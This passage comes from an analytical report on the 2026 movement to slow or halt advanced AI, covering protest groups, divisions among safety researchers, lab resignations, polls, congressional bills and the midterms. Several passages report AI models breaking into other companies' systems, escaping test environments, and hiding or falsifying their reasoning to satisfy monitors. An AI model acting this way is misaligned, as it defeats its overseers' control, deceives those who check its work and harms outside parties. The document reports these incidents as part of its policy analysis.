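Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has campaigned against the use of AI in surveillance and war, took a position between the two camps. Its director, Evan Greer, explained it in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*, a statement issued on 14 September 2026 as AI executives were calling for a pause. Greer wrote that nobody could really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts and the communities AI has harmed most, and to pass strict rules.

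It is reasonable to trust executives' warnings about AI more than their proposals for regulating it. An executive who says his product might kill people risks lawsuits and regulation, so the admission deserves some weight, especially when scientists with nothing to sell agree. His proposal for a law deserves much less, because he may prefer a law that his smaller competitors cannot afford to obey.

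Greer also wanted rules that did not undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and change. This position conflicts with a pause, because a worldwide limit on training would have to cover open models too, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Greer and Owen could jointly demand that companies answer for the harm they cause, but they would disagree about who may publish a model.

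### The charge that the protests are manufactured

Critics of the movement say that a few rich organisations or foreign governments are behind it. Greenfield (2026), writing from the American right, makes this charge in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*. He objects that Sanders held an event at the Capitol with Chinese professors who had worked on their country's AI rules, and that the Future of Life Institute was involved. He adds that the institute has advertised fellowships on joint US-China governance of AI.

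The claim about funding is partly true. The institute is PauseAI's largest funder, and it also organised the October statement and the Pro-Human Assembly, a large meeting in Washington in September 2026. Several campaigns would suffer if it withdrew its support. Irreplaceable was also planned by experienced organisers rather than formed spontaneously by neighbours, and it has a page advertising jobs.

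But paying organisers is different from inventing public anger. PauseAI's budget comes to about $13,000 a year for each country where it works, which is too little to pay for many crowds. The people from Devon objected to a particular building near a particular town, and one of them said that hundreds of residents had attended public meetings about it. Anyone paying for protesters would presumably have hired more than the two dozen who gathered outside OpenAI in October, so that small turnout may be the strongest evidence against a manufactured movement.

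Greenfield's evidence about China shows that the institute wants Chinese experts involved in an agreement. Anyone who wants a worldwide halt has to talk to China, so one would expect this whether or not Beijing had any influence. He offers no record of Chinese money reaching a protest group.

### Conservatives and churches

Protests in London and San Francisco mostly attract people on the left, but the organisations that sign statements are more politically varied. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 has the support of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, as well as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to America's main union federation, and Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Sanders and Randi Weingarten, the head of a teachers' union, appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly that September.

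Conservative and religious signatories are often closer to Ruth than to Owen. Someone who believes that a machine should not raise children, comfort the dying or replace a husband will not change her mind if an engineer proves it safe. In 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI and human dignity. But a church can care about human dignity without supporting a ban, and the declaration itself is about keeping people in charge of AI. Some of the bodies that signed it might be content with better rules, so they can't all be counted as opponents of human-level AI.

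The right also has a particular difficulty with a pause. Greenfield thinks there are good reasons to worry about AI, but what alarms him most about its opponents is their talk of "global governance". PauseAI wants an international agency that approves large training runs, and without something similar, a halt would depend on countries trusting each other. A conservative parents' group can campaign with PauseAI for a national law on chatbots but may object to foreign inspectors in an American data centre.

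## How AI researchers and safety advocates divided

The people who build AI and those who study its dangers are as divided as the marchers. Many of them, including some whose job is to help build superintelligence, think it could kill everyone.

### Tegmark's two camps

Shortly after the Future of Life Institute published its 2025 statement against superintelligence, its president, Max Tegmark, argued in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that people in AI safety had split into two camps (Tegmark, 2025). Members of Camp A, which he labelled "Race to superintelligence safely", think somebody is bound to build superintelligence because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should do it first. Members of Camp B think nobody should race, because people could not control superintelligence or would lose their freedom or their lives to it.

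Tegmark thought the camps also disagreed about regulation. Camp A tended to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wanted binding standards like those for medicines, which companies cannot sell until independent experts approve them. He pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the 2023 sentence about extinction. When he offered the 2025 statement to the head of every leading American AI company, none signed.

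Signatures are an imperfect test of belief. An employee at one of the top companies told Tegmark he would sign if he did not fear for his career. Tegmark suggested that such people promise to sign once five or ten colleagues had agreed to do the same, so that nobody had to go first.

Several people who accepted that there was a serious disagreement disliked how Tegmark framed it. One commenter thought that asking people to pick a side would make them loyal to a faction, when they should be examining a particular belief. Another said two incompatible strategies did not make two groups, since most people in the field were confused about a hard problem and might change their minds. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, called the framing counterproductive and described two plans instead of two camps. Tegmark's defenders answered that if one strategy would kill everyone, somebody had to say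 so, even if it offended colleagues.

Policies are easier to sort into the two camps than people are. Camp B includes both Owen, who would build the machine once researchers had shown it to be safe, and Ruth, who never would. Leila works for a Camp A company but would welcome a way to slow everyone down. In an informal poll of effective altruists, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted a pause now and 21% wanted one if AI crossed some threshold. Another 31% preferred other regulation, and 5% wanted to speed up in a safe American laboratory. Only 39 people voted, so the 5% was about two people. One critic replied that the movement's large donors, some with investments in Anthropic, had more influence than its voters and were much closer to Camp A.

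The argument has become personal. Matthew Barnett, who had warned in 2023 that a pause could become indefinite, left a research group that studies AI trends and co-founded a start-up that aims to speed up AI development. Holly Elmore called him a traitor. Barnett denied misusing any donor's money and said he was still an effective altruist. Others pointed out that he had argued openly against a slowdown for years.

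### The case for working inside a laboratory

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a more careful company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He hoped that a careful company could succeed commercially and make its rivals compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

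Critics reply that a careful company speeds up the race, because one more strong competitor gives every other company a reason to hurry. Anthropic was a strong competitor partly because some of its founders had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI.

Both sides could be right, and an example with invented numbers shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose a careless company working alone would build superintelligence with a 20% risk of extinction, and a careful one with a 10% risk. If the careful company joins the race, both have to hurry, which raises the risks to 25% and 15%. If each company is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is still 20%. The careful company reduces the risk only if it is more likely than not to finish first, or if its rivals copy its safety methods.

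Leila's choice is a little different, because her employer will exist whether or not she works there. She has to ask whether she does better safety work than her replacement would, and whether employing people like her makes the company look safer than it is.

### Successors and sceptics

Researchers who would accept machines as humanity's successors fit into neither camp. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for this succession but not fear it. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his reasons were that no government speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most power.

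Sutton argues that AI will succeed humanity, but this doesn't show that succession would be good. A treaty would also try to change the first step of his argument. He recommends welcoming succession because he holds a separate belief that intelligent machines could be worthy descendants, whom people might regard as they do their children. Others who share his optimism think that any superintelligent being would discover the correct morality, or that whoever is most intelligent deserves to rule. De Garis's Cosmists at least admitted that the people they put at risk had not consented.

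A larger group thinks the extinction argument is unsound. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will be able to make AI systems obedient. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions take decades to reorganise.

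LeCun is right about domination, but the people who fear extinction mostly don't rely on machines wanting to dominate. They argue that money, computers and freedom from interference would help a machine achieve almost any goal, an idea they call instrumental convergence. His confidence that machines will obey also looks less justified since the summer of 2026, when models broke into other companies' systems without anyone asking them to. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that businesses will adopt AI slowly, but that would not prevent an accident with a model its developer had never released.

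### What researchers say in surveys

The figures of 5% and 10% that Grace reported for the median researcher came from a 2022 AI Impacts survey with 738 respondents. AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. A separate question was about the same outcome resulting from people failing to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%.

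One cause of extinction can't be more likely than all causes together. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests many gave rough impressions rather than careful estimates. Protesters should therefore be cautious about quoting such figures as if they were engineers' estimates of the risk of a plane crash.

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of those invited responded, 2,778 in all. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.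 Only about 5% chose "much slower", the answer closest to a pause.

Fear of extinction was common among researchers in 2023, but support for anything like a halt was rare. Many presumably thought that a 10% risk was worth taking, or that slower progress would not reduce it. These answers are three years old, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

A smaller survey by Severin Field, published in 2025, helps explain the disagreement. Of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. That doesn't prove them wrong, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about the danger, but many had evidently not considered and rejected the main argument.

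### A resignation and a call to slow down

Opinion inside the companies shifted quickly in 2026. That July, employees of several leading developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition prevented any of them from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" that research. Signatories did not have to agree that the tools should be used yet.

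On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that ten days later OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI broke no promise, because the pause covered only part of its work, but such a pause was far from the halt that PauseAI wanted.

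Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and left the industry. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

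Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure on them, though he did not call it fake, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also said private companies should not decide alone whether to build such machines. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but kept racing because they trusted nobody else to win.

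People had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), publicly agreed with the warning. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

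Hubinger and Coxon had almost the same view of AI's dangers, but Coxon left because of them and Hubinger stayed. Tegmark's classification would therefore put them in different camps.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay. He had come to think that, besides investing in safety, companies had to slow the rate at which their models improved so that safety work could keep up. He proposed a fairly mild slowdown rather than a pause, and promised that progress would "still seem fast". Altman backed him the same day and said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made about outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also responded favourably. Mark Zuckerberg rejected calls to cooperate on safety, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement.

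In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown than its rivals, and might gain if the agreement kept every company in its current position. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it does not show that Amodei was insincere or that a slowdown was a bad idea.

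### The antitrust suit

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer customers, so Amodei asked the government for a waiver that would let the companies discuss their pace of development. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for a waiver a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which would make subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*), most of which dated from 12 September. The suit also cites the July statement by employees (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,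 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The subscribers don't object to each company slowing down on its own for safety. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies governed its safety. But the companies say competition prevents them from slowing down alone. In Grace's game, each player does best by not building if it expects the other to hold back too. If a court accepted the subscribers' argument, companies could not privately agree to hold back. A law that imposed the same limit on all of them would avoid this problem.

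The suit may still fail, because several executives who praise the same idea in public have not obviously made an agreement. But it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the kind of conditional promise that Stop the AI Race asks every laboratory head to make.

OpenAI did stop alone that month, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A leading company can therefore pause for eleven days without waiting for its rivals, but it is much less clear whether one could pause for six months, as the 2023 letter asked.

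### OpenAI's staff and its president

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor, used internal messages to describe a revolt over funding for Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised it $50 million. The group opposed candidates who wanted strict AI rules or a moratorium on data centres, and helped to defeat one of them, Alex Bores, in a New York primary.

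In June OpenAI said publicly that Brockman was acting in a personal capacity. Some employees were not satisfied and gave more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a message in which Brockman told staff he felt terrible about the distraction. He had given $25 million and had no plans to give more "at this time".

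The employees' donations came to less than 1% of what Brockman had already given. If their complaints helped stop him from giving his second $25 million, objecting affected about 125 times as much money as donating. The group had also become unpopular with politicians and voters, so the employees were not solely responsible. They did not ask OpenAI to stop building anything, and within days of Brockman's retreat becoming public, reports named the company as a backer of a new group that would try to prevent data-centre moratoriums.

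Other staff may have lost their jobs for dissenting. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) covered reports on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed safety experts. One campaigner complained that Altman was calling for a slowdown while allegedly firing "the very people hired to keep us safe".

### Models that staff fear to release

On 24 November the news site Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' debates. The sources said the models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

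Some of these insiders thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, which would put them in agreement with PauseAI on the main question, though not necessarily on its marches. The report relies mostly on anonymous sources and uses the word "many" without giving figures, so it cannot show how large either group is.

Staff also debated keeping future models inside the companies, which would sell products based on them without giving customers full access. This would do little to address Owen's concern, because a model could escape from its developer's computers before release, as OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic itself told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Ruth might find keeping models internal worse than releasing them, since a few companies would have abilities that nobody else could use or inspect.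 Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and had already delayed training one model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

### What insiders can do for a movement

Insiders are useful to opponents partly because they are hard to dismiss. When a protester says that AI might kill everyone, Gordon, the critic who thinks there is nothing to halt, can answer that advertising has misled her. That answer is less convincing against Hubinger, who told the public that his own employer had no plan. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and he had given up his job at the company, which makes that motive less likely. His warning came just before the surge in sign-ups at PauseAI's British branch.

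Their opinions are not a neutral sample, however. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to join a company trying to build it, so some of the fear that Marks describes may predate their employment. Their observations are more valuable than their predictions, because an outsider cannot know that an unreleased model falsifies its reasoning unless somebody inside reports it, and a legislator can ask a company about a particular test only after hearing that it took place.

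Employees can also refuse to work. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board took him back within days. The employees were defending their chief executive and, in many cases, the value of their shares, whereas a strike to slow AI development would mean acting against both.

The sums have since grown. Anthropic went public on 19 November and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. At that price, an engineer with a thousandth of one per cent of the company would own $17.5 million in shares, and a long pause might wipe out much of that. Employees who have sold their shares can afford to resign, but the most worried may leave first, which would make the remaining staff less concerned on average.

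A walkout at one company would also help its rivals, which is Leila's reason for staying. Employees would do better to act together across companies, as the signatories of the July statement did. American antitrust law has long exempted ordinary union activity, so employees may be freer than their employers to coordinate in this way. A strike over the pace of research would be an unusual test of that exemption, though.

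AI researchers may not have long to try withholding their work. Knitters who owned their frames could hurt an employer this way, but AI researchers own neither the chips nor the models. Their power comes from rare skills, which a model will also have if the companies succeed in automating AI research.

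## What the public thinks and what politicians have done

If a model could do AI research, researchers would lose their bargaining power but voters would keep theirs. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. It is less clear how many want it to stop, and few seem to choose a candidate on that basis.

### From unease to votes

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It named no outside sponsor. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of about three points. Another 27% chose "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence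 is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

Someone who wants AI to develop a tenth more slowly and someone who wants a permanent ban would both answer "too fast". The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about something closer to a halt and published the results in October 2025, the same month as its statement against superintelligence. The figure was again 64%, this time for people who thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This total combines the two views, so it cannot show how many people want a permanent ban.

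Politicians also care about salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters whose views match the AP-NORC figures, so that 640 think AI is developing too fast and 80 too slowly. If 2% of the first group and 30% of the second choose a candidate on this issue, a cautious candidate gains about 13 votes and an enthusiastic one gains 24, even though eight times as many voters share the cautious candidate's view.

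In exit polls from the November 2026 midterm elections, big majorities of voters opposed a data centre in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but a voter can have several major factors, and data centres were not the most important one. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, whose party is much friendlier to data centres.

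In a larger survey, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The survey covered about 80,000 people in all 50 states, PBS News reported. If each person could name only one issue, that left about three in ten for everything else, including AI. Some people may have named the economy partly because of data centres, which many Americans blame for higher electricity bills, whereas fear of extinction has no such connection to household budgets.

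### How wording changes the result

In January 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 2,344 British adults about several possible AI laws. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, paid for the survey. Of those asked, 87% supported making developers prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, but only 60% supported outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. The same people answered both questions, so the 27-point gap must come from the questions themselves. Requiring proof of safety resembles the rules for medicines, whereas a ban means giving the technology up. But if no developer could prove that a superintelligence was safe, requiring proof would keep it off the market too.

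A sponsor with quite different aims found an even larger majority for caution. In spring 2025 Gallup polled Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States stay ahead of China. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Gallup named the benefit of the rules in its question but was vague about their downside. Fewer people might have chosen the slower option if Gallup had told them that it could delay a medical treatment.

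Seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their own community, according to a Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). This is weak evidence of support for a national halt, because people often refuse a prison or a rubbish dump nearby while wanting their country to have one. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) also cites Gallup and says that 72% of respondents mentioned the environment or their quality of life. These are good reasons to oppose a data centre, but they would not apply to a quiet, solar-powered one that was training a superintelligence.

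### A broad majority and a growing party gap

In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control, workers and innovation, but they differed more on the environment and foreign competition. The Pew Research Center had found almost no party gap in 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew asked a different question, so comparing the two surveys doesn't prove that the parties have moved apart. But President Trump spent September 2026 arguing against a slowdown, and voters often adopt the views of a leader they already support.

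For now, most Americans seem to share a fairly mild view of AI rather than being split into two hostile camps. Labow reports that when people were asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither.

Politicians are more divided than voters on data centres. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on a scale from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The two parties had similar averages on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Republican voters who oppose a local data centre therefore often have no candidate in their party who shares their view.

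Men and richer people tend to be more enthusiastic about AI. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and found that 47% of men and 35% of women supported developing AI. Support was 59% among people with household incomes above $100,000 and 33% among those with incomes below $30,000. These figures predate ChatGPT, and the income gap may have changed since AI began to threaten well-paid office work.

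Opinion varies more between countries than between these groups. Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, not including China, and found that half of adults in the United States and in Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. In many of the countries, older people were less enthusiastic than younger ones. A worldwide halt would depend on countries where people worry less, including South Korea, which makes many of the memory chips that AI companies need.

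### Which messages move people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested a claim made by some critics of the 2023 pause letter, that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described harms it was already causing, or praised its benefits, and then answered questions about their worries. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

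The result, published in 2025, is encouraging for a coalition that wants to campaign on both. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because the experiments did not examine what newspapers print or parliaments debate. They also measured concern immediately afterwards, and someone who feels more worried in a survey may not join a march or change their vote.

Campaign advertising is weaker evidence because voters were not randomly assigned to see it, but it shows what well-funded professionals expected to work. Newsweek estimates that Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres. The ones it describes were about electricity bills, tax breaks and corruption. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, and won. Husted had sponsored a bill to stop consumers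 paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need, but it did not pass.

Losing jobs may be the easiest worry to explain, because it doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from the voluntary guidelines of the Stop Rogue AI Act to a permanent ban. The table lists four bills that are stronger than that act.

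| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Make developers submit their most powerful models for federal testing before release |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Bernie Sanders (independent), Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards |
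| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make developers able to shut down their models, and let the government order emergency action |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new department has made rules |

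The two bipartisan bills would let companies keep building stronger models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme as mandatory for any developer above a set threshold of computing power. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Neither bill would satisfy Owen, since a kill switch is useful only if somebody notices the danger in time and the model has not copied itself elsewhere.

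The two bills that would impose a halt come from the left. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) went to the Senate's commerce committee on 25 March. It covers new construction, so companies could go on training models in existing data centres. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists the conditions for lifting the moratorium. AI would have to be safe, workers would have to share in the gains, and data centres could not raise electricity prices or harm communities and the environment. Even if researchers solved the safety problem, construction could not resume until Congress had also settled who should profit from AI.

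Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on 23 September. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders's office calls "the corporate death penalty".

It is not quite certain which systems the bill would ban. The official summary sets the threshold at matching human performance, whereas Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions only exceeding it. Either the sponsors changed the wording or the reporter shortened it. Roll Call also reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans. That clause might cover some existing models whichever threshold applies, because insiders have reported models that misstate their own reasoning.

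The sponsors argue that voluntary promises have failed. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their systems became too dangerous for their safeguards. Anthropic removed its pledge in February 2026, arguing that less careful rivals would dominate if it stopped alone, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Leila gives the same reason for staying at her laboratory. A law that bound every American company would partly address that concern but not the worry about China, so the bill would also require the State Department to seek international agreements.

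Some employees of AI laboratories support the ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names two, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also takes the danger seriously, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call he wanted a more measured approach. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

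Trump opposes all of this. At the United Nations that week he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Progressives hope to make the ban an issue in the 2028 presidential race. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quotes Sanders as saying that candidates have to start talking about it now. Two possible Democratic candidates, the governors of Maryland and California, had acted on AI in the previous few days, but both chose regulation and oversight rather than a ban.

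### British parliamentarians

In Britain, ControlAI lobbied members of Parliament individually. In February 2025, 16 of them called for a law aimed at superintelligent systems, and by December more than 100 had joined, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith. In their statement, they say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

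The signatories make up about one in fifteen members of the two houses, and many sit in the Lords, where nobody faces re-election. They asked for regulation rather than a ban, although their description of superintelligence would seem to justify a ban. The request was also modest because they were partly asking the government to keep the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules for the most powerful models.

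### Data centres on the ballot

Opponents won their clearest victories in local votes on data centres in November 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, wrote two days after the election that voters had rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A later count by Slade and colleagues, who write for a campaigning news outlet, gives 44 of 47, with 77% of voters in favour of some restriction. Their article also gives a slightly different tally, because officials were still counting. Ohio held 21 of the measures.

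Ballot measures are better evidence than candidates' results because no party label appears beside the question. But few people voted on these measures. Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes in total, about 5,700 per measure and far less than 1% of everyone who voted in the midterms. The measures also tended to be in places where people were already angry enough to put one on the ballot, so a national referendum would probably produce a narrower result.

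### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped to fund, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The dispute was therefore between two parts of the industry over regulation, and neither called for a halt.

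According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. More than a quarter of it went into one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally by defeating Bores.

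After that the networks mostly avoided close contests. Shortly before election day, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the observers he interviewed thought the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Spending on a safe seat can't change who wins, but it may earn some goodwill from the winner. The main exception was South Carolina, where two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

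### What the midterms showed

Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centres helped shape important races. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, treats public hatred of data centres as the main lesson of the election.

The evidence for this is suggestive but flawed. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters by its own scoring, but it is impossible to tell whether that is a high proportion without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. In the Senate, only two of the five defeated Republicans were boosters, which is 40%, though Newsweek printed 60%. A Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says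 exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the group that publicised the poll, campaigns on the environment and had an interest in the result.

Another, simpler explanation is that it was a bad year for Republicans. The president was unpopular, prices were high, and data centres gave Democrats a concrete way to talk about both. In the closest races, most Republicans with AI money lost, whichever of the two networks had supported them. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI policy, the Republicans Public First backed should have done noticeably better.

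The result still gives opponents of human-level AI some encouragement. Politicians now know that they can attack an AI project and win, which few would have assumed in 2024. But a senator who won her seat because of voters' concerns about electricity bills has no obligation to Owen, and politicians have not yet seen a candidate win because of a promise to stop superintelligence.

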